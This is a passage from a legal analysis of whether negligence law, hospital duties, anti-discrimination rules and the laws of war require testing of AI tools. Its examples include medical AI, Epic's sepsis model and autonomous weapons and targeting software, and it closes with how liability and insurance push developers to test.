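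The House of Lords qualified this rule in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy suffered brain damage after a hospital doctor failed to come when he had trouble breathing. The experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor who did come would have put a tube down his throat. The family lost. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said a judge may reject a medical opinion that has no logical basis, though this will seldom be right. He also discussed *Hucks v. Cole* (1968), which a maternity patient won after her doctor failed to give her penicillin for an infection. One judge in that case had said courts should look hard at a gap in professional practice that exposes patients to grave danger, particularly if doctors could close it easily and cheaply.

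Suppose a family doctor uses an AI tool that suggests drug doses, and it suggests a dangerous one for a patient with failing kidneys. Under *Bolam*, the doctor could argue that responsible colleagues also trusted the tool. After *Bolitho*, those colleagues would need a better reason for their trust than the tool's popularity, such as published tests on patients with kidney disease. The doctor doesn't have to run those tests personally, but most colleagues would probably expect the doctor to look up the dose, which takes a minute.

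### The eye test in Helling v. Carey

American judges occasionally find a whole profession's practice careless, as Hand did with the tugs that had no radios. The best-known medical example is the Washington Supreme Court's *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling got contact lenses from her eye doctors in 1959 and saw them again many times from 1963. In October 1968, Dr Thomas Carey measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

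Experts for both sides agreed that ophthalmologists didn't routinely test people under 40 for glaucoma. Carey testified that the disease affected about one in 25,000 people in that age group, compared with two or three in a hundred older people. The jury found for the doctors, but the Washington Supreme Court reversed the verdict and ordered a new trial on damages only. Justice Hunter wrote that the test was simple, relatively inexpensive and harmless, and that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law for not giving it to the patient in time.

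The court never estimated what it would cost to test everyone. If each test cost $5, an invented figure, doctors would spend about $125,000 to find one young patient with glaucoma, plus the cost of further tests for healthy people with high readings. Saving someone's sight might well be worth that much, but this isn't obvious enough for a court to decide the question instead of a jury. The court could have ruled more narrowly that Helling's repeated complaints should have made her doctors suspicious, because the experts agreed that doctors should test patients whose symptoms suggest glaucoma. Justice Utter, who agreed with the result, thought it illogical to call doctors careless when they had taken all the usual precautions. He would have preferred to hold them strictly liable.

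Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a bill that originally measured doctors by the skill and care that others in their profession "practiced", but legislators changed this word to "possessed". In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the state's Supreme Court relied on that change to hold that *Helling* still applied, reasoning that ophthalmologists possess the skill to do a simple test even if they don't routinely do it. Two justices objected that the legislature had plainly meant to restore the rule from before *Helling*. Utter then wrote the majority opinion in *Harris v. Groth* (1983), which held that medical custom is only some evidence of reasonable care. Patients in Washington still usually need an expert witness.

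Few courts elsewhere have followed *Helling* in finding doctors negligent for omitting a test their profession didn't require. But the American Law Institute moved some way towards Washington's general approach in 2024, when it approved its first Restatement on medical malpractice. Its standard is the care that similar providers would regard as competent. Aaron, Robertson and King explain in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) that juries applying this standard could sometimes override customary practice, though many courts will continue to rely on custom for now.

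*Helling* would support a claim against a doctor who skipped a quick, reliable check on a particular patient. It is a weaker precedent for requiring doctors to evaluate AI tools, because that takes data, statistical skill and time that a doctor doesn't have between appointments. It is more reasonable to expect a hospital to do that work.

### The hospital's own duty

In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), an 18-year-old had broken his leg. After a doctor put the leg in a plaster cast, his toes became swollen and dark, and surgeons eventually amputated the leg below the knee. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital for its own carelessness. The jury could have found that too few nurses were checking the patient's circulation, or that the hospital should have insisted on a second opinion. The court also let jurors consider the hospital's bylaws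 and national accreditation standards as evidence of what it should have done.

Pennsylvania's Supreme Court gave a fuller list of duties in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991). Hospitals must take reasonable care to maintain safe and adequate facilities and equipment, employ competent doctors, oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and enforce adequate rules for patient care. The patient has to show that the hospital knew or should have known about the problem.

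The duty to maintain adequate equipment seems to cover local validation, which means testing a tool on a hospital's own patients or their records. Hospitals calibrate a new scanner before using it, and nurses may rely on an AI warning just as heavily. A hospital that never tested the tool might say it didn't know about the fault, but that excuse should fail as it did for Buick, because what a hospital "should have known" includes what a reasonable check would have revealed.

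Validating software doesn't interfere with doctors' decisions, because measuring a tool's error rate doesn't overrule anyone's judgment. Any reluctance by courts to let hospitals interfere in those decisions is therefore not a good reason to excuse hospitals from validation. Hall, who helped to draft the new Restatement, explains in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that the Restatement avoids requiring hospitals to supervise medical decisions as doctors make them. He also says that hospitals owe a duty of reasonable care when they choose to make or actively review medical decisions. A hospital that installs software to check every patient's treatment for mistakes has arguably chosen to review those decisions. Hall leaves open whether AI will push courts towards much broader hospital liability.

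### Testing a sepsis model

Hospitals have good evidence that a tool can work much worse for their patients than its developer reports. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

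Researchers used a measure called AUC to test how well Epic's model separated patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63.

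At the alert threshold the researchers chose, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays and missed two-thirds of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors hadn't given them antibiotics in time. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't allowed for the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. If hospitals must tune the model, that is a good argument for local validation, because they can't tune it without measuring how it performs.

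Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* calculated an average AUC of 0.65 for the original model. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, individual studies found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital couldn't have known where it fell in that range without testing the model locally.

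Epic has since released a second version, so the Michigan figures don't show how the current model performs. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, a large improvement. But the model's performance still varied considerably between institutions, and it produced many false alarms, so the study recommends that each hospital validate it locally.

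After these studies, a hospital would struggle to argue that it had no reason to check a sepsis model. It could run the model for a few months without showing staff the alerts, then compare the model's predictions with the patients' outcomes. With 200 sepsis cases, the hospital could estimate the share of cases the model catches to within about seven percentage points. A rural hospital with fifteen cases a year couldn't do this alone, but it might meet the standard of reasonable care by relying on results from similar hospitals.

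The hospital should also compare the tool with whatever it replaces. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello imagines software that scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse when the risk of sepsis reaches 25%. Previously, nurses had screened patients at the start of each shift. If the hospital ended those checks without finding out whether the software missed more patients than the nurses did, a patient whose sepsis went undetected would have a strong argument that the hospital had been careless.

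American hospitals may soon get less information from developers. Since January 2025, federally certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 types of information about the tool, including how the developer validated it and how well it performs. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) explains that HTI-5, a rule the US Department of Health and Human Services finalised in October 2026, removes this requirement. Most of the rule takes effect in late December. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the whole package is projected to save $1.55 billion in compliance costs.

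A hospital, like any other deployer, owes reasonable care even when it doesn't have the developer's test results. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) advise hospitals to negotiate their licences with developers carefully.

### How judges and jurors treat medical software

Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so Mello and Guha looked at how courts treat software in general. Stanford's Scope blog reports that they analysed more than 800 tort cases. The relevant ones included claims over software that managed patients' care, advised doctors or controlled devices such as surgical robots. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), they describe the signals from these cases as "somewhat faint". They recommend taking more care with a tool if it is likely to make mistakes that staff are unlikely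 to notice and that could cause serious injury. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a 2026 industry report, still finds no clear framework for claims against AI developers.

Experiments give some idea of how jurors might react. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked a representative sample of 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Each participant read one of four versions, in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants thought a doctor who accepted the advice had acted more reasonably than one who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect the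 doctor.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a case about a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 73% sided with the patient if an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. The figures for lung cancer were 79% and 64%.

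Participants in both studies read short summaries and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate together. Participants also judged the doctor's decision, not whether the hospital should have tested the AI. But the radiology study suggests that a hospital's testing could help its staff. In the brain-bleed case, participants were less likely to blame the radiologist if they learned how often the AI was wrong. A radiologist who rejects an AI warning can more easily defend that decision if the hospital has found that most such warnings are false.

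Without those figures, a cautious radiologist might order a follow-up scan after every AI warning, exposing healthy patients to needless tests. The law would then encourage doctors to follow AI without giving anyone a reason to check whether it is reliable.

### The federal rule on discrimination

One federal rule requires American hospitals to look for the risk of discrimination in their decision tools before anyone is injured. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal funding. Under section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), providers have "an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify decision tools that use variables measuring any of these characteristics. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination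 from each one. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools* notes that the rule even covers flowcharts.

The rule doesn't explicitly require testing. A hospital could begin by asking the developer which variables a tool uses, and could sometimes reduce the risk by switching to a version without the variable in question.

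Some discriminatory tools use none of the listed characteristics. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that selected patients for extra help by predicting their medical costs. The software didn't use race, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so it underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Correcting this would have increased Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Section 92.210 also generally bans discriminating through decision tools, which might cover such software, but finding the problem required comparing results for Black and white patients, because a list of variables wouldn't have revealed it.

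Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which don't include section 92.210, and confirms that the others still apply.

Enforcement is less certain. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for unintentional discriminatory effects under its regulations for Title VI, a civil rights law that covers race, color and national origin. Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital might argue that the same limit should apply to Section 1557. The July rule didn't repeal the duty to make reasonable efforts, but HHS now seems unlikely to pursue a hospital whose tool unintentionally works worse for Black patients. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as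 evidence of intentional discrimination.

### Can patients sue the device's maker?

Federal law sometimes prevents patients from suing the company that made a faulty medical device. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing safety requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them. Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after its catheter burst inside him during heart treatment. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law preempted, or overrode, his negligence and strict liability claims because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding form of review. A patient can still sue if the company broke a federal requirement, such as by failing to carry out a study that the FDA had made a condition of approval, and state law imposes a matching duty.

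Most AI devices reach the market through an easier process called 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a failed pacemaker component to proceed because clearance had focused on equivalence, not safety. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours reviewing a device for clearance, compared with 1,200 for approval.

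A patient injured by a cleared AI device can usually argue that better testing would have led to a safer design or a better warning. Some hospital software never goes through FDA review. Epic's original sepsis model reached hospitals without it, so there was no federal approval to override a patient's claim.

*Riegel* generally doesn't protect the hospital. If an approved AI scanner often fails on images from a hospital's older machines, a patient can claim that the hospital never checked whether the two worked together. That claim is about how the hospital used the scanner, not how the manufacturer designed it. The hospital may be the only organisation the patient can sue.

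### Could doctors have a duty to use AI?

If AI becomes clearly better than ordinary care, a patient might sue a hospital for not using it. Stanford HAI notes that older decision-support software has prevented injuries, and that failing to adopt new tools could eventually be seen as harmful.

Some of the best evidence so far comes from breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, January 2026) compared AI-supported screening with the usual practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. The software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk, and usually only the high-risk ones went to two radiologists. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and didn't produce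 more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

This is impressive, but it probably doesn't make screening without AI negligent yet. Under *Bolam*, a radiologist could point to many responsible colleagues who still read mammograms without AI. American courts that rely on custom would probably reach the same result until more clinics used AI. *Helling* doesn't clearly help the patient either, because AI screening still misses about a fifth of cancers, whereas the court believed the eye-pressure test would certainly have revealed signs of glaucoma.

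A clinic following the Swedish example would also need to check that the software worked with its own machines and patients. American clinics commonly have one radiologist read each mammogram, so they couldn't assume they would get the same benefit. A duty to adopt AI would therefore usually include a duty to test it.

A woman whose cancer went undetected would still have to prove that AI would have found it. Radiologists working without AI missed 26.2% of cancers in the trial, and those using it missed 19.5%. If radiologists using AI found every cancer that those without it would find, they would catch only about a quarter of the cancers that those without it missed. AI would therefore probably have missed the woman's cancer too, and she would lose on those averages alone. But clinics keep old mammograms, so her expert could run the software on her own images and see whether it marks the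 tumour.

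## Do the laws of war require armed forces to test AI?

No treaty expressly requires armed forces to test AI before they use it in war. But an army that uses an untested AI weapon near civilians will probably break rules that already apply to it. The most important are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Article 57 of the Protocol requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all their operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and must take "all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack" to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

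Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. Reviewers may reject a weapon or approve it with conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon that soldiers may use only against unoccupied structures and vehicles.

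### Which countries do these rules bind?

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States and Israel haven't, but they are still bound by customary international law, the rules that states follow consistently because they believe they are legally obliged to. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty to verify targets is one of these rules. The American military also accepts in its manual a duty to take feasible precautions in attack.

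It is less clear whether customary law requires states to review new weapons. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, few non-members remain whose behaviour could show that a separate custom exists. Buchan adds that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews, so most of the Protocol's members probably neglect Article 36. The United States reviews its weapons, but says it does so as a matter of policy and "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel praises legal reviews without saying that custom requires them.

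Buchan finds another basis for the duty in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which binds both countries. It requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the laws of war, and he thinks a state can't do that without checking a weapon before its troops use it. This reading is sensible, but the duty it creates begins only shortly before a weapon enters service and covers only the laws of war. The Article 36 duty begins when a state first studies the weapon and also covers other law, such as human rights law.

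### Why taking precautions seems to require testing

Suppose an army wants to send autonomous drones, which find and attack targets without further human intervention, to destroy rocket launchers mounted on lorries. The commander has to estimate how many civilians the attack would kill, which depends on how often the drones mistake an ordinary lorry for a launcher. Nobody can work out that error rate just by reading the software, so somebody has to measure it in conditions similar to those of the attack.

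The army has tested the drones only on a range in clear summer weather. The planned attack would take place in winter, with smoke in the air and tarpaulins over many of the lorries. There are four launchers in the area and 100 civilian lorries, each carrying two people. With some invented error rates, the average results would be:

| | Test range | Battlefield |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers the drones recognise | 95% | 75% |
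| Civilian lorries they mistake for launchers | 0.5% | 8% |
| Launchers destroyed | 3.8 | 3 |
| Civilian lorries destroyed | 0.5 | 8 |
| Civilians killed | 1 | 16 |

A commander who relied on the test-range results would expect one civilian death instead of sixteen, and so couldn't properly judge whether the harm would be excessive. The army could probably have found the problem with a fairly small trial. If it had shown the drones 50 civilian lorries in winter smoke, there would have been about a 98% chance of at least one mistake.

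The argument for a duty to test is that commanders must estimate the harm an attack will do to civilians. To do this for an AI weapon, they need to know how it performs in the conditions of the attack, and they can't know that unless somebody has evaluated it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war, similarly says commanders must do everything feasible to obtain information about an attack's foreseeable consequences. It says that using an autonomous weapon whose effects they can't sufficiently understand and predict is "tantamount to blind firing", which violates the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC draws a comparison with guided bombs, where a commander has to know whether a bomb follows GPS or a laser because an enemy can defeat GPS guidance with false signals and laser guidance with smoke.

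The drones might not be lawful even with the summer figures, in the ICRC's view. The ICRC says that switching on an autonomous weapon to attack military vehicles is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes.

Battlefields also differ from test ranges because the enemy tries to make weapons fail. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes autonomous weapons as "inherently less reliable" in armed conflict than in peacetime, partly because of hacking and deception. Buchan mentions that someone could alter a school bus's appearance so that a system mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. A test without such tricks may be a poor guide to how a weapon will perform in war.

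The error rate matters much less, however, when a commander uses the weapon where there are no civilians. Since 1980, warships have carried Phalanx, an automated gun that shoots down incoming missiles, mostly far from civilians. An army that can't afford winter trials could restrict its drones to an area it knows has no civilian traffic. The law therefore doesn't always require the trials, but without them the army can lawfully use the drones in far fewer places.

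The ICRC and Sari also disagree about when commanders must verify a target. The ICRC thinks that when commanders switch on an autonomous weapon, they must be satisfied that anything that triggers a strike will be a lawful target. Sari replies that the duty concerns the particular target the weapon will hit, and nobody can finish verifying that target before the weapon has found it. If he is right, the weapon does part of the verification itself, which makes testing more important because the commander may have no other evidence that it does this properly.

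### How much testing is feasible?

The ICRC accepts that what is feasible depends partly on the military situation. An army that expects to lose a city tomorrow can't spend three months on winter trials. It may be able to use the drones lawfully after a day of rough tests, provided the expected harm isn't excessive and it has no safer way to stop the attack.

However, according to the ICRC, choosing an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different one. If the army also has remotely piloted drones, whose operators could look at each lorry and hold their fire, Article 57 may require it to use those instead.

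A harder objection is that most of Article 57's detailed duties apply to people who "plan or decide upon an attack". The engineers who trained the drones' software two years earlier didn't plan this attack, and neither did the official who cancelled the winter trials to save money. The engineers' company isn't a party to the treaty. By the time Article 57 clearly applies, it may be too late to test.

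Article 36 partly fills this gap because it binds the state while it is developing or buying the drones. Buchan explains that a state buying them from a company has to do its own review and can't just accept the company's assurances, partly because sellers may exaggerate a weapon's accuracy and partly because the state may use it alongside equipment the seller never considered. The state is in a similar position to a business that deploys another company's chatbot.

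But Article 36 doesn't prescribe a test method or a maximum error rate, so one defence ministry might demand 10,000 trials while another accepts 100. States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can't tell which ministry has been careful. The required review is legal rather than technical, although Buchan says the reviewers must understand the test results well enough to judge whether the weapon is lawful. Even excellent results may not satisfy them if nobody can explain why a system distinguishes soldiers from civilians so well, because its success may be "more luck than judgement".

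It is therefore much easier to say that an army broke the law by doing no tests than by doing too few. An army that used the drones on a busy winter road without testing them in bad weather would struggle to show that it had taken all feasible precautions. If it had tested them on 50 lorries and seen one mistake, lawyers could disagree about whether it should have done more.

In a good review, the reviewers can at least pass the results on to the people who need them. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much worse at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewers could give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use the vehicle.

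### Software that recommends targets

Armies also use decision-support tools, which analyse information and make recommendations but don't fire weapons. Buchan discusses two that Israel has used in Gaza. Lavender flags people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as possible targets. Human analysts check the suggestions before officers decide what to attack.

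These tools aren't weapons, but Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare. Buchan uses a common definition of "means" that includes equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. He concludes that states must review tools like Lavender and Gospel, but not software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review a separate targeting tool. The ICRC's papers on autonomous weapons don't cover decision-support tools.

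Article 57 applies to the attack either way. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army approved wide use of Lavender after intelligence officers checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked as suspected militants and found it was right about 90% of the time. His sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name. Israel's military has denied using AI to identify suspected militants and says analysts verify targets independently.

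If Abraham's account is accurate, the army evaluated the tool but didn't do enough with the result. At that error rate, a list of 10,000 names would include about 1,000 people who didn't belong to either group. Commanders who know this have to take feasible steps to find those people before anyone attacks them, and 20 seconds is very little time to do it.

### Does a software update need a new review?

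States must review "new" weapons, and a modified weapon can count as new. Buchan thinks it does only if the change is material. Under that test, a state wouldn't need another review to make an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel, but it would need one to change software that defends its own computer networks so that it pursues attackers into their networks. The ICRC says a new review is necessary if a change, including one that results from machine learning, affects how an autonomous weapon selects or attacks targets. Australia goes further and says its reviews will continue throughout an autonomous weapon's life.

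Buchan's rule is reasonable for most equipment but hard to apply to AI, because engineers often can't tell whether an update is material until they have tested it. If they retrained the drones' software to recognise a new type of launcher with a long metal frame, for example, the drones might start to mistake lorries carrying ladders for launchers. The army could repeat a fixed set of tests after every update and carry out a full legal review only if the results changed noticeably. This would take far less work than a full review each time, and would be safer than relying on engineers to guess which updates are material.

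### American testing policy

American policy contains more specific rules on testing than the treaties do. Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons must go through realistic testing and work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Changes to the software require further tests. Senior officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service, though the department exempts some human-supervised defensive systems. Sari (2026) still relies on the directive's January 2023 version.

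This is close to a real duty to evaluate, because someone inside the department can stop a weapon that hasn't passed. But the directive is an internal instruction that the department can rewrite, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior officials' approval for urgent military need. Civilians injured by a badly tested weapon can't sue for a breach of the directive. The directive also generally doesn't cover separate software that only recommends targets.

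### The United Nations talks

A treaty could give other countries similar rules. In 2024, a group of government experts began drafting possible elements of one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the group's draft report of July 2026 would require autonomous weapons to be tested and evaluated, including in "realistic and variable operational environments". The draft would also require the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be adequately predictable and reliable.

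The ICRC called the draft a strong basis for negotiations but asked states to go further by banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Testing would then be easier, because a warship is much less likely than a lorry to change from a military object into a civilian one between the test and the attack.

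Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, urged caution about testing based on "realistic simulations". Simulations are useful because engineers can repeat them thousands of times without endangering anyone. But a simulation includes only the weather, traffic and enemy tricks its programmers thought of, so an army also needs to test the real weapon outdoors.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair later told a United Nations meeting. Turkey said it would join only on the understanding that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations.

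A review conference in Geneva then had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty, and it ended on 21 November without agreeing to. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. The requirements in the July draft are not binding, and because the new talks require consensus, either country can block a duty to test.

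### What happens to an army that doesn't test?

A state that violates the laws of war must compensate the state it has wronged, but enforcing this duty is often difficult. The International Court of Justice can decide such cases only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the computerised Aegis air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran took the United States to the court, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting that it had broken the law.

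Carelessness usually isn't enough to convict someone of a war crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander who launches a disproportionate attack is guilty only if he knew that it would cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. If the army had never tested its drones in winter, that might help the commander's defence, because he could truthfully say he didn't know they would hit eight lorries.

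Some courts have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so in 2003 when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. Under that approach, a commander whose engineers had warned that the drones were untested in smoke would be more likely to be convicted, but one who never thought to ask might still be acquitted.

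Victims generally can't sue under international law, and national courts often reject their claims. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an airstrike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing dozens of civilians. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected their relatives' claims in 2016. It held that the German law on compensation for officials' wrongs doesn't cover military operations abroad, and that the colonel couldn't have recognised from the information available to him that civilians were there. With an AI weapon, the information available to a commander depends heavily on what the army chose to test.

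### Can victims sue the weapon's maker?

The families of some of the airliner's passengers also sued the United States and companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected their claims. American law lets people sue the federal government for many kinds of negligence, but not over its forces' combatant activities in wartime. The court applied the same exception to the companies because it thought that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people whom armed forces attack in battle.

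*Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) gives contractors another defence. A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

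The last condition gives suppliers little reason to look for problems. A company must tell the government if it discovers that its drones fail in smoke, but it has nothing to report if it never tests them in smoke. However, the requirement of precise specifications may be hard for AI companies to meet. A defence ministry can't approve a trained model's response to a lorry under a tarpaulin in as much detail as it can approve a drawing of a hatch. If the contract required only a drone that recognises launchers, a claimant could argue that the government never approved the defect.

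The US Supreme Court narrowed contractors' protection in April 2026. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, was seriously injured in 2016 when an Afghan worker set off a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield. He sued the military contractor Fluor for failing to supervise the worker, an employee of one of its subcontractors. A lower court blocked the claim under the combatant-activities exception. The Supreme Court disagreed, explaining that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it "to do the very thing challenged". Hencely's claim concerned conduct that the military hadn't authorised and that allegedly broke its instructions. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*.

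Under this reasoning, if the army's contract required winter trials and the company secretly skipped them, the company could hardly say the government had directed it to do so. If army officials had cancelled the trials themselves, *Boyle* might still protect the company. *Hencely* is less certain to help the families of people killed in the drone attack, because Hencely was an American soldier suing over security on a base, not over a weapon that American forces had fired in battle.

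### Crootof's proposal for war torts

In a 2016 article, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof pointed out that an autonomous weapon could do something that would normally be a war crime without any human having intended it or acted recklessly. She proposed that states should be strictly liable for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, and called these violations "war torts".

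She widened the idea in *War Torts* (2022), which proposes requiring states to pay for harm to civilians from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict. The families of the sixteen people in the lorries could then claim compensation without proving that the army should have held winter trials, or even that the attack was illegal. The army would also have a financial reason to hold those trials, because it would pay less compensation if its drones hit fewer civilians.

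This would help victims greatly, but the states that would pay the most are among the least likely to agree to it. A rich state might also treat compensation as an ordinary cost of war, particularly if the sums were small. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan often gave a few thousand dollars to the family of a civilian they had killed, but made clear that the payment was voluntary. Payments of that size would give an army very little reason to test an expensive weapon more thoroughly.

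## Can liability after an injury make developers test beforehand?

Expected damages can give a developer a good reason to test its models before release. Suppose a company sees a one-in-ten chance that a flaw in its chatbot will lead to a verdict of about $243 million, like the one against Tesla. Its expected loss is about $24 million, so it should be willing to pay $2 million for a test that would find the flaw and $10 million to fix it. This reasoning is weaker when the test results would help claimants, and it fails when damages would far exceed what the company could pay.

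### How lawsuits reward testing

Testing makes an injury less likely, and under negligence law the test records also help the company defend itself if an injury happens anyway. Kierans and colleagues cite research done with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that a nuclear operator's records of good safety management can significantly reduce its liability and help it get insurance. Ramakrishnan points out that a company's chief lawyer can tell executives that following the best testing practices gives them some protection from a ruinous judgment. Under strict liability the lawyer can't say this, because careful testing is no defence.

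Lawsuits also uncover information. To prove carelessness, an injured person's lawyers look for rushed launches and ignored warnings, and what they find can hurt a company more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan cites studies suggesting that reputational risk deters companies more effectively than potential financial losses, and evidence that private lawyers' investigations have helped prompt car recalls.

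Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. A manager who cuts a month of testing to meet a launch date may have changed jobs by the time anyone has to pay damages.

### What insurers are doing

An insurer that must pay for a developer's mistakes has a reason to ask how the developer tests its systems. It can charge careful companies less, or refuse to cover a company that won't run certain tests. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that American fire insurers promoted brick buildings in the 1700s, and that car insurers later funded crash-safety ratings and lobbied for airbags. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks data on AI risks should be easier to get than data on nuclear power once was, because testers can attack a live model cheaply to see how it fails.

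Insurers can push companies to test their systems only if those companies expect to be liable. The comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work without liability.

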